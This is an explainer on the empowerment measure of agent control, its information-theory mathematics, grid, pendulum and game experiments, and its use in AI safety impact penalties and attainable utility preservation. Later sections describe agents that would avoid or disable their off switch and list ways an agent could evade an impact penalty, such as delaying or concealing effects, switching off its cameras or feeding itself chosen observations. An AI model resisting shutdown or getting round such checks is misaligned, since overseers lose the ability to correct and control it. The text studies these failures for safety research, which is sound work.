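# Salge, Glackin and Polani's "Empowerment – An Introduction" and Its Use in AI Safety

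## What empowerment measures and how it is calculated

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a program, can influence its world in ways that it can itself perceive. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire in England, introduced the measure in 2005 in two conference papers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* and *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. *Empowerment – An Introduction* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) reviewed the work that followed, and Springer published it in 2014 as a chapter of *Guided Self-Organization: Inception*. Later papers cite either the chapter or the 2005 papers for essentially the same definition.

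The chapter begins by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even if they had no bottle to open and hadn't imagined their whole lives with and without a corkscrew. Salge and colleagues compare this with the general preference for being rich, healthy and free. They suggest that all these cases involve preparedness, since people like to keep their options open, other things being equal. Empowerment is their attempt to quantify this preparedness. Their biological hypothesis is that such a measure could stand in for evolutionary fitness, which no organism can calculate for itself.

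Empowerment is meant to be local, universal and task-independent. "Local" means that an agent needs to know only how its surroundings will respond over the next few steps, not how the whole world works. "Universal" means that one formula covers any agent whose interactions with the world can be described in probabilities. The examples from 2005 were the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, seemingly different goods that all bring more options. "Task-independent" means that the formula contains no goal or reward.

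### From entropy to empowerment

The mathematics comes from the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess, and its entropy is 0.469 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once you know Y. Subtracting it from H(X) gives the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), which is how many bits, on average, you learn about one variable from knowing the other.

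A channel is anything that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities. How much information gets through depends partly on how often the sender uses each input, since someone who always sends the same message conveys nothing even over a perfect line. Channel capacity doesn't depend on this, because it is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of input probabilities can achieve.

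Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent as sender and receiver at once. The action A is the message, the later sensor reading S is what arrives, and the world in between is the channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(a) of I(S;A)

If an agent has a hundred actions and all of them lead to the same sensor reading, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about two situations it can tell apart, it has 1 bit. In general, an agent with E bits of empowerment can effectively choose among 2^E outcomes.

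This first form assigns the agent a single number, wherever it happens to be. The state-dependent form fixes the state of the world, r, and asks what the agent could do from there:

E(r) = max over p(a) of I(S;A | r)

General and state-dependent empowerment can differ a great deal. Suppose a light switch is wired one way in half of all rooms and the opposite way in the rest. Across all rooms, "up" and "down" each turn the light on half the time, so general empowerment is zero. But in any particular room the switch works perfectly, and an agent that knows how the room is wired has 1 bit of empowerment. An agent that knows only part of the state, which the chapter calls a "context", has empowerment between these two values or equal to one of them. Chen and Prokopenko (2025) point out in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* that an agent can only use empowerment to guide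 its actions if it can distinguish different states of its environment.

Looking one action ahead is often too short to show anything interesting. In n-step empowerment, A stands for a sequence of n actions, where n is called the horizon, and S stands for the sensor reading after the last one. The formula stays the same because the calculation treats each sequence as a single action.

### Causes, sensors and possibilities

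Salge and colleagues define the channel by intervention, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They write p(s|â) for the probability of reading s when something outside the loop sets the action to a, and the hat marks the intervention. Correlation between actions and readings is not enough, because a common cause can produce it. If an agent puts up an umbrella whenever it sees dark clouds, the mutual information between umbrella and rain is well above zero, though umbrellas do not bring rain. To find out what the umbrella does, someone has to put it up at times unrelated to the weather. Observed data are enough only where one can rule out a common cause and any influence of the reading on the action.

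Empowerment also counts only influence that the agent's own sensors can register. In an example from the second of the 2005 papers, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make one particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of this, directly or indirectly, the patient will never know of that control, and it adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. Another example in the same paper is turning a page with the left hand or the right. These count as one action for a sensor that registers only which page is open, but as two for an agent that also feels its hands. The value therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of the sensor. It does not depend on whether the influence is useful, so an animal in a lightless cave gains empowerment if it can make a flash visible to its own eyes, even if the flash serves no purpose.

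Empowerment depends on what an agent could do, not on what it actually does. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the example of a car with a full tank, which has more empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can bring about more outcomes. It has this advantage even when parked. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, suggest picturing the agent without its controller, as an "empty shell", and asking what a free chooser could do with the remaining body. The maximising probabilities p(a) are therefore used to score a state. An agent that seeks empowerment moves towards states with high scores, rather than choosing its actions at random with those probabilities.

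### Counting outcomes in a world without noise

When every action has exactly one result, the formula reduces to counting. Write the mutual information as H(S) − H(S|A). Someone who knows the action then knows the reading too, so H(S|A) is zero and only H(S) remains to maximise. Entropy is largest when all possible values are equally likely, and for N values it is then log₂ N. The agent can always achieve this by picking one action for each reachable reading and choosing evenly among them. Hence

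E = log₂ N,

where N is the number of reachable outcomes that the sensor can distinguish. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, a paper of October 2026, *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026), credits the chapter with this result, though the 2005 papers had already used it for the case of a grid.

On that grid an agent can step to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In the open, one step can end in five cells, so empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a dead end, three of the moves run into walls and have the same effect as staying, so two outcomes remain and empowerment is 1 bit. Over n steps in the open, the agent can reach every cell at most n moves away. There are 4 cells at distance one, 8 at distance two and so on, plus the starting cell, which adds up to 2n² + 2n + 1. Five steps can reach 61 cells, so five-step empowerment is log₂ 61 = 5.93 bits.

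The agent has 5⁵ = 3,125 different five-step sequences. If each ended in a different cell, empowerment would be 11.6 bits, but it is lower because most of them lead to the same cells by other routes. The amount of computation still depends on the number of sequences, which reaches nearly ten million at ten steps.

### Noise and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting reachable outcomes doesn't work when actions have uncertain results. For example, an imaginary lamp might obey its on/off switch 90% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. Whichever setting the user chooses, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the lamp remain. The lamp's entropy is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the user chooses "on" and "off" equally often. Empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. A user who always chooses "on" sends no information through the switch but still has 0.531 bits of empowerment.

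The symmetry of the lamp makes the best probabilities obvious. In most noisy cases they are not, and the usual way to find them is an algorithm from 1972 that, as Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm*, recount, Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut proposed independently in identical form. It starts by giving every action some positive weight, normally the same for all. For each action a it then calculates

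d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [ p(s|a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over the possible readings s, and p(s) is the probability of s under the current weights. This d(a) expresses how distinctive the results of an action are against the average of all of them. The weighted average of the d values is the current estimate of empowerment. Next the algorithm multiplies the weight of each action by 2 to the power d(a), rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and begins again. It stops when the estimate has all but ceased to change.

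A second invented lamp illustrates the process. Its first button always turns it on, its second always turns it off, and its third turns it on or off with equal probability. With equal weights on the buttons, the lamp is on half the time. The first two buttons each have d = 1, and the third has d = 0 because its results match the average. So the first two weights double, the third stays the same, and rescaling gives the second row of the table.

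| Updates made | On | Off | Coin flip | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 3 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.059 | 0.941 |

As the weight on the coin flip shrinks, the estimate rises towards 1 bit, the same empowerment the agent would have without the third button. An extra action adds no empowerment if it only produces a random mix of the other actions' results.

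The chapter takes logarithms to base 2 but writes the re-weighting step with "exp", which normally means powers of e. The standard algorithm uses the same base for both. Mixing the bases would make the first two weights above grow by a factor of 2.72 at each update instead of doubling. This would change the intermediate estimates, although the process would still end at 1 bit in this example.

Continuous actions and sensor readings need a further assumption, because a real number without noise can carry unlimited information, which can make the channel's capacity infinite. The fast method that Salge and colleagues describe treats the sensor reading as a linear function of the action plus Gaussian noise, and limits the average strength of the actions. Communication engineers had already solved the resulting problem. Salge and colleagues use this method in their pendulum experiments.

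### Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment

All the calculations so far are open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In the closed-loop form, the agent can choose later actions based on what it has observed since it started. Suppose a lamp starts on or off with equal probability, and the agent can then press a button that switches it. If the agent must decide whether to press the button before seeing the lamp, the lamp ends up on half the time either way, so the agent's empowerment over the final state is zero. An agent that can look first can guarantee either result, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

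Feedback complicates the mathematics, because actions that respond to readings correlate with them in both directions. Salge and colleagues credit the remedy to a Hertfordshire doctoral thesis, Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), which used a quantity called directed information. It adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the newest reading beyond what earlier readings had already revealed:

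I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁)

This leaves out the influence of readings on actions. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all ways of behaving that respond only to the past. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) explains that closed-loop empowerment is never below the open-loop value, because the maximum is taken over behaviours that include blind sequences, and the final reading is part of the series of readings. In the paper's worked deterministic example, the two values are equal.

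Salge, Glackin and Polani use the open-loop form because it is simpler. In a footnote, they guess that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios but require much more computation. That was reasonable for the deterministic grids used in much of the early work, but it looks doubtful when the environment is noisy. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) trained open-loop and closed-loop agents on grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. In the largest, a 25-by-25 grid of four rooms, the open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different places in 25 steps, and the closed-loop agent 45.9. In an open six-by-six grid, with six steps, the open-loop agent could reach 2.7 and the closed-loop agent 5.8.

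Those numbers come from learning agents, so some of the gap may reflect how well each one learned. In a second test, Gregor and colleagues avoided this problem for open-loop empowerment by computing its values exactly with Blahut–Arimoto. The test environment has a narrow corridor leading to an open square, where two kinds of cell alternate like those of a chessboard. Only left and right moves are safe on one kind, and only up and down moves on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a corner from which it rarely escapes. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that cannot observe its position soon loses track of which kind of cell it is on. Open-loop empowerment in the square was low and fell as the horizon grew from one step to six, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent that could observe its position learned to move around the square safely. In this environment, the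 choice between open-loop and closed-loop empowerment changes which states score highest and therefore what an empowerment-seeking agent would do.

Both the open-loop and closed-loop forms remain in use. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) cites the 2005 work and the chapter together and defines empowerment over open-loop sequences. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite only the 2005 work for the original definition. They chose the closed-loop form because the person in their model observes the state of the world while acting.

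## What agents that maximise their own empowerment do

Intrinsic motivation is a drive that comes from an agent's own situation rather than from an external reward or assigned task. The best-known kind is curiosity. In the artificial version that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, a program receives an internal reward for being where it still has something to learn, so it avoids both what it can already predict and pure noise. Empowerment instead gives every state a score, and an agent that maximises it moves towards higher scores whether or not there is anything new there. Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity and stress that it is not meant to make agents explore. An agent that knows little about its world but has high empowerment where it is can stay there, while a curious agent would explore.

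In most experiments the agent chooses greedily. For each available action, it predicts the next state and calculates that state's n-step empowerment, averaging over the possible next states if the outcome is uncertain. It takes the action with the highest score, then repeats the process from the new state. The agent uses the n-step action sequences only to calculate empowerment and never has to carry one out.

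### Three hypotheses

Salge and colleagues set out three hypotheses behind this research and say that none of them has conclusive support.

The behavioural hypothesis is that evolution produced organisms which, when they have no specific goal, behave as if they were maximising their empowerment. They need not calculate channel capacities to do this. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) provides some evidence for the hypothesis, reporting that children and adults are sensitive to controllability when they intervene in a system to find out what causes what. But people may like control for other reasons, for instance because a system that responds reliably is easier to learn about.

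According to the evolutionary hypothesis, natural adaptation increases organisms' empowerment. An animal gains nothing from a sensor that registers only things it cannot affect, or from a muscle whose effects it cannot perceive, so selection should remove them. The chapter describes a simulation in which a genetic algorithm arranged an agent's sensors around the source of a marker substance. Agents that started near the source evolved sensors that located it in two dimensions, while those that started far away evolved sensors that registered little more than its direction. These designs are sensible, but the algorithm selected for empowerment directly, so the result cannot show that selection for survival would increase it. As a better test, Salge and colleagues propose evolving agents for some other objective and checking whether their empowerment rises.

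The AI hypothesis is that empowerment can give machines a task-independent motivation that helps with a range of goals. Most of the experiments are relevant to this hypothesis.

### Mazes, boxes and taxis

In a 2005 experiment, Klyubin and colleagues placed their grid agent in a 10 × 10 maze, where they again only had to count the cells it could reach.

| Horizon (steps) | Empowerment (bits) | Reachable cells |
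|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 to 2.32 | 2 to 5 |
| 2 | 1.58 to 3.70 | 3 to 13 |
| 5 | 3.46 to 5.52 | 11 to 46 |
| 10 | 4.50 to 6.41 | about 23 to 85 |

The cells with high ten-step empowerment were mostly those with the shortest average path to the rest of the maze. An agent that expects a goal but doesn't yet know what it is would do well to wait in such a cell. Jung, Polani and Stone (2011), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, compare such an agent to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. The agent finds the cell by looking only a few steps ahead, even though a cell's centrality depends on the whole maze. Salge and colleagues say that nobody knows in general when a local score will match a global property like this.

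In another experiment, Klyubin and colleagues put a box on an endless grid and used a horizon of five steps. They varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense where the box was.

| | Agent cannot sense the box | Agent can sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box does not move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

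A fixed box blocks movement, so an agent standing next to it can lose up to three of its 61 reachable cells. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, the box doesn't affect its empowerment. Being near the box increases empowerment only if the agent can both push and sense it, because two routes to the same cell then count as different outcomes if they leave the box in different places. From the best position, the agent can reach 221 distinguishable combinations of its own location and the box's. An empowerment-maximising agent would therefore approach a box it can push and sense but keep away from a fixed one, though the formula is the same in both cases.

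Jung and colleagues found something similar with a simulated taxi on a 5 × 5 grid. Three-step empowerment was higher near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, because the pick-up and drop-off actions work only at those places. A taxi driver would have to visit the same places, though the calculation involved no fares or instructions.

### Horizon and resolution

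Empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere more than five cells from the box, so the agent has no reason to move towards the box. The calculation leaves out anything beyond the horizon, even what Salge and colleagues call a disastrous "cliff". A longer horizon helps, but the number of action sequences grows as 5ⁿ, where n is the number of steps in the horizon. In 2011, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv proposed "impoverished empowerment", which reduces the computation by keeping only the few sequences that add most to the score and building longer ones from their endpoints.

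Even with unlimited computing power, looking too far ahead can make empowerment the same everywhere, so that it no longer helps the agent choose between places. With 100 steps, an agent could get from any cell of the maze to any other, and its empowerment would be log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits wherever it stood. Sensors that are too good have the same effect. If the agent could sense every action it had taken, each five-step sequence would produce a different reading, and every cell would score 11.6 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods of the Trojan War, who had to act through humans of limited knowledge and power to interact meaningfully. Somebody therefore has to choose how far the agent looks ahead and how finely it senses, and the chapter leaves open how to choose.

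### Balancing without being told to

Jung and colleagues' pendulum experiment is the best-known demonstration of empowerment in a continuous system. A motor turns a pole but is too weak to lift it in one movement, so the pole has to swing back and forth to gather energy. The agent had five motor settings and looked three steps ahead, which gave it 125 possible action sequences. Starting with the pole hanging down, it swung the pole up and kept it balanced until the 20-second run ended. Its movements were nearly the same as those of a controller they had optimised specifically for this task.

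Two harder tasks gave similar results. A simulated rider kept a bicycle upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. A two-part gymnast swung itself up into a handstand, though its actions included a ready-made balancing controller that works only close to that position.

No one gave these agents a goal, but human expectations entered through the settings. Jung and colleagues informally searched for the shortest horizon that achieved "the desired effect" in each task, and chose the amount of noise by trial and error. In the chapter's version of the experiment, other settings made the pendulum oscillate or stay at the bottom. Jung and colleagues describe all three tasks as "survival-type", meaning that a mistake leads to a state with few or no options, so the usual goal and the empowered state coincide. Empowerment would not help someone who wanted the pole held at a slant,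 because an agent that maximises it does not seek goals in low-empowerment states.

In another test, the agent had to learn how the pendulum behaves. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard learning algorithm with an explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided up the possible states, but then did somewhat better at that goal. Not all of the difference in speed comes from empowerment, because the two agents used different methods to model the pendulum, and Jung and colleagues gave the empowerment agent a bonus for actions whose results it could not yet predict. They had to add this bonus because empowerment, unlike curiosity, does not itself reward exploration.

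### Stronger actuators can reverse the ranking

For continuous systems, the fast method in the chapter splits the link between actions and sensor readings into independent channels. Each channel has a gain σ, called a singular value, and the agent divides a limited power P among the channels. With noise of variance 1 in each,

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), where the Pᵢ add up to at most P.

The preprint prints σᵢ without the square. The formula above is the standard one from communication theory.

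An agent might have squared gains of 4 and 0 in state A, which give it one good channel, and 2.25 and 2.25 in state B, which give it two mediocre ones.

| Total power | State A (bits) | State B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.243 | 0.154 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 3.61 |

A weak agent has more empowerment in A. But each further unit of power put into the same channel adds less than the one before, so above a power of about 1.38 the two channels of B give the agent more empowerment. The world is the same in both rows, so the switch from A to B comes only from the agent's greater power.

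Salge and colleagues observed such a reversal in the pendulum. With a weak motor, hanging straight down had low empowerment. With a stronger one, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around that position, and the pendulum stayed there instead of swinging up. Their explanation is that a strong agent can reach everything it needs from the bottom without complicated manoeuvres. This is a problem for safety testing, because what a weak agent does under this objective may be a poor guide to what a stronger one will do.

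### Survival as part of the objective

The chapter equates zero empowerment, the lowest possible value, with the agent's death, and concludes that maximising empowerment provides a natural drive to avoid death. In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues had suggested how to model this. Once a predator eats the agent, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. Jung and colleagues treated a fallen bicycle in the same way.

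Empowerment is zero in any state where every action leads to the same sensor reading. Death is one such state, and so are paralysis and, for a computer program, being switched off. Salge and colleagues do not discuss off switches, but an AI that maximised empowerment and could foresee its own shutdown would have the same reason to avoid it as the bicycle rider has to avoid falling. Safety researchers usually expect AI systems to protect themselves as a means to their other goals, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An empowerment maximiser would do so without any other goal, because its objective is to keep its options open.

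The agent would still be driven to stay alive even if its empowerment were the same in every state it could survive, as with the Greek gods. The maze has no deadly cells, but if one were added, its empowerment would be zero, while that of every other cell would be 6.64 bits. The agent would avoid the deadly cell and have no preference among the rest. This drive depends on the agent's foresight, so it offers no protection from a danger that lies beyond the agent's horizon or is missing from its model.

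### Sharing a world

When agents share a world, one agent's actions can increase or reduce another's options. According to the chapter, Capdepuy found that in some situations one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, in others selfish agents all ended up with a lot of it, and in some the agents settled into complicated equilibria. In one simulation, the agents could sense only the density of other agents around them. They had to stay close enough to have something to sense but far enough apart to move, and they formed structured groups. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* also reports characteristic forms of organisation in a pair of agents joined by a tendon and in a simulated flock.

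*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that an empowerment-driven agent may get stuck on any controllable object with many states, such as a switch with a lot of settings, much as some people get hooked on computer games. Another agent can disrupt this habit by interfering with the switch, which makes its results less predictable and so less attractive. But two agents may also implicitly agree that each keeps its own object.

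Abel and colleagues define a counterpart to empowerment called plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They prove that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity, and that its plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. In a two-player game of poker, for example, each player is part of the other's environment, so Alice's empowerment is Bob's plasticity. A player with more chips can place more bets and so has more influence over what the other does.

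They also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same period have a fixed combined limit, so both cannot be at their maximum. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse constantly receives new information. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. A mouse that maximised empowerment would go to this second room, where nothing happens unless the mouse causes it. An agent could get round the trade-off by alternating between periods of learning and periods of control.

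### Looking ahead with open eyes

All the grid and pendulum agents above used open-loop empowerment, which scores a state by what the agent could do with action sequences fixed in advance. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) gives a case where this fails. In its "Windy Bridge" test, a three-step bridge leads over deadly water to a large open area, and the wind sometimes pushes the agent in a random direction. Most fixed sequences end in the water, so open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge, and a greedy agent never crosses. The paper's closed-loop version, process empowerment, assumes that the agent can correct its course on the way, and this score rises steadily across the bridge. Without wind, the two versions give the same score.

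In two more tests, Tiomkin and colleagues combined empowerment with a given task. In the first, an agent was instructed to keep moving right down a hallway, where a horseshoe-shaped obstacle would have trapped it. Without noise, both process and open-loop empowerment steered it around the obstacle. When a fifth of its moves were random, only process empowerment did. The second test used a racetrack, where the instructions sometimes sent the agent off the track and killed it. Process empowerment again worked under noise that made open-loop empowerment fail. The chapter had left open how to combine empowerment with explicit goals, and this is one way that works, at least in small grid worlds.

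Process empowerment is the maximum, over all ways of reacting, of

I(Sₙ ; A₁…Aₙ, S₁…Sₙ₋₁ | s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state and Sₙ the final reading. The readings along the way count as part of the input, which has an odd consequence. Suppose that a coin lands at random after the agent's first action, whatever the agent does, and then lies still. The earlier reading predicts the final one perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit, although the agent controls nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their measure includes the influence of noise. They keep it because a version without the intermediate readings has no equally ready algorithm.

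### From grids to open-ended games

Empowerment can still be calculated exactly only in small worlds. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) notes that even a direct method from 2021 requires a finite set of actions, and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. For continuous control systems, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) provide an efficient algorithm in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*.

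Researchers who work with neural networks usually estimate empowerment rather than calculate it exactly. In 2015 Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende trained a network to predict which sequence of actions an agent had carried out, based on where it ended up. If the network always identifies the right sequence among eight equally likely ones, the agent's empowerment is at least log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A less accurate network gives a lower bound, but the bound never exceeds the true empowerment. This "variational" method doesn't require a list of all sequences or a ready-made model of the world, but it estimates only open-loop empowerment, and it worked mainly in simple settings.

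Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, replaced fixed action sequences with skills, which are behaviours that respond to what happens. Their system trains one network to carry out many skills and another to identify each skill from its results. A state scores higher when the second network can tell apart more of the skills started from it. A separate policy then learns to move to high-scoring states.

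They tested it in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 17 actions and 1,345 numbers describing what the agent observes. The agents gathered resources, made and used tools, and built houses at night, when enemies appear, although they received no reward specifically for doing any of this. However, Ji and colleagues chose what counted as influence, and in Crafter they counted only changes to the agent's inventory. If they had included health, the agent would have scored points for being able to lower its own health. It is not very surprising that the agents collected things, because the measure was based on the inventory. The houses are more surprising, because shelter doesn't directly add anything to an inventory and helps only by keeping the agent able to use one.

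## Limiting and measuring an AI's own power

A machine with a lot of influence over its environment can do a lot of damage, so a designer might want to keep its empowerment low. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of research problems about AI accidents, discusses this idea under the heading "Penalize Influence" and cites Salge, Glackin and Polani's chapter for the measure.

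Amodei and colleagues start with a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but could hardly list everything else a robot might damage, such as sockets and walls. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be harmful on average, since the current state of the world may already reflect what people want.

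They would also prefer the robot not to get into a position where it could easily cause side effects. It shouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, for example, even if it never uses the water there. Empowerment seems to measure this kind of potential. An agent locked in a small room has little of it, and an agent with a key has more. The designer could therefore have the agent maximise

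reward − λ × empowerment,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### What goes wrong with the penalty

Amodei and colleagues say that penalizing empowerment would not quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls what happens, not how large the effects are. Suppose an agent can choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million homes. That choice gives it at most 1 bit of empowerment. The grid agent of 2005 had 2.32 bits in the open just because it could take one step, so the penalty would be larger for being able to take a step than for being able to cut the power.

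Empowerment can also overstate an agent's impact. If someone writes down everything the agent does, each sequence of actions leaves different notes behind, so the agent has maximum empowerment with hardly any impact. For the grid agent's five-step sequences, that would be 11.61 bits, about twice what it gets from walking around. This example relies on Amodei and colleagues' definition of empowerment, which is over the state of the world. Under the chapter's definition, the notes would count only if the agent could read them, but a penalty based on that definition could be lowered by an agent switching off its own cameras.

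Finally, the penalty can encourage the damage it should prevent. While a vase is whole, the agent can break it or leave it, a choice worth 1 bit of empowerment. Breaking the vase removes that choice and lowers the penalty, so the agent could gain by doing it. It could gain even more by disabling itself, which would reduce its empowerment to zero.

A more basic difficulty is that a robot needs influence over the box to move it, so a penalty on all influence interferes with the task. The designer could limit the penalty to parts of the world unrelated to the task, but would then have to list those parts, and the idea was attractive because it would make such a list unnecessary.

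Amodei and colleagues still found empowerment encouraging because it shows that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence. They suggested looking for variants that capture that notion more precisely.

### Attainable utility preservation

An impact measure is a penalty meant to stop an AI from changing the world more than its task requires. Attainable utility preservation is an impact measure that looks at goals the agent could achieve instead of outcomes it could distinguish. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post that introduced it, says that impact "isn't quite" about empowerment. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) object that empowerment depends too much on how the designer encodes the agent's actions. For instance, if the blackout button kept a log, an agent that set the button once an hour could produce two different logs in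 that hour, which is 1 bit. If it set the button every minute, it could produce 2⁶⁰ logs, which is 60 bits, though the same million homes would be at stake.

In their method, the agent has a set of auxiliary goals alongside its task. Q_i(s,a) is the most reward it could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written ∅:

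Penalty(s,a) = Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,∅)|

The agent then maximises

R(s,a) − λ × Penalty(s,a) / Scale(s),

where R is the reward for its task and Scale(s) is usually the sum of all the Q_i(s,∅). Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and one of them requires an intact vase. Smashing the vase reduces that value to 0, so the penalty is 10 and the scale is 30. With λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.22 of reward.

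The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in a test where the agent could get a crate permanently stuck in a corner. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one goal often ruins many others.

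They ran five tests in small grid worlds. In three, the agent had to reach a goal without, respectively, trapping a crate, bumping into a person or disabling its own off switch. In another, it had to stop a vase from reaching the end of a conveyor belt and not put it back on the belt afterwards. In the last, it had to leave a moving pallet alone. They also tested relative reachability, an impact measure that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalises an agent only for making states of the world harder to reach.

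| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility preservation, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

An agent's behavior in the vase test depends on what it compares its actions with. Relative reachability compared them with a world in which the agent had never acted, where the vase falls off the belt and breaks. After collecting its reward for rescuing the vase, the agent put it back on the belt to bring the outcome closer to that world. Attainable utility preservation avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

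The agent in the bottom row had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so the two options looked almost the same. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, the penalty was 1 when it should have been 250.

The method deals with the vase objection, because it penalizes the agent for changes such as breaking a vase. Someone taking notes adds little to the penalty as long as none of the auxiliary goals concerns the notes. The blackout button is harder to handle, because the penalty now grows with the damage, but only with damage to the agent's own auxiliary goals. If none of these goals depends on electricity, the agent still receives almost no penalty for cutting the power to a million homes.

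### Why gains in ability count as impact

Because the formula takes absolute values, it also penalizes the agent for becoming more capable. This seems counterproductive when the task requires better tools or more knowledge. It could also make the agent less helpful, since many things that would increase people's abilities, such as a new source of energy, would increase the agent's too.

Turner and colleagues defend using the absolute value with the example of shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch the agent off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any of its auxiliary goals, whereas hiding would keep them all achievable. Hiding therefore counts as a gain, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to it, which is why the losses-only agent in the table disabled its off switch. The bucket of water is similar, because carrying it into the room adds to what the robot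 can do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also keeps the absolute value, on the grounds that it helps to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

The strength of the penalty, λ, also has to be set. In the grid worlds, reaching the goal ended the episode and any further chance of achieving the auxiliary goals, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. If λ was too small, side effects returned. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ while the system is running, which gives a statistical guarantee on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run.

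A clever agent might also get around the penalty. *Towards a New Impact Measure* lists several ways, such as delaying an effect until after the period the penalty covers, or concealing it so that people don't react. An agent could also build a device that feeds it observations chosen to keep its auxiliary scores unchanged. The post proposes penalising any action that does not bring the main goal closer, but leaves open whether that would be enough.

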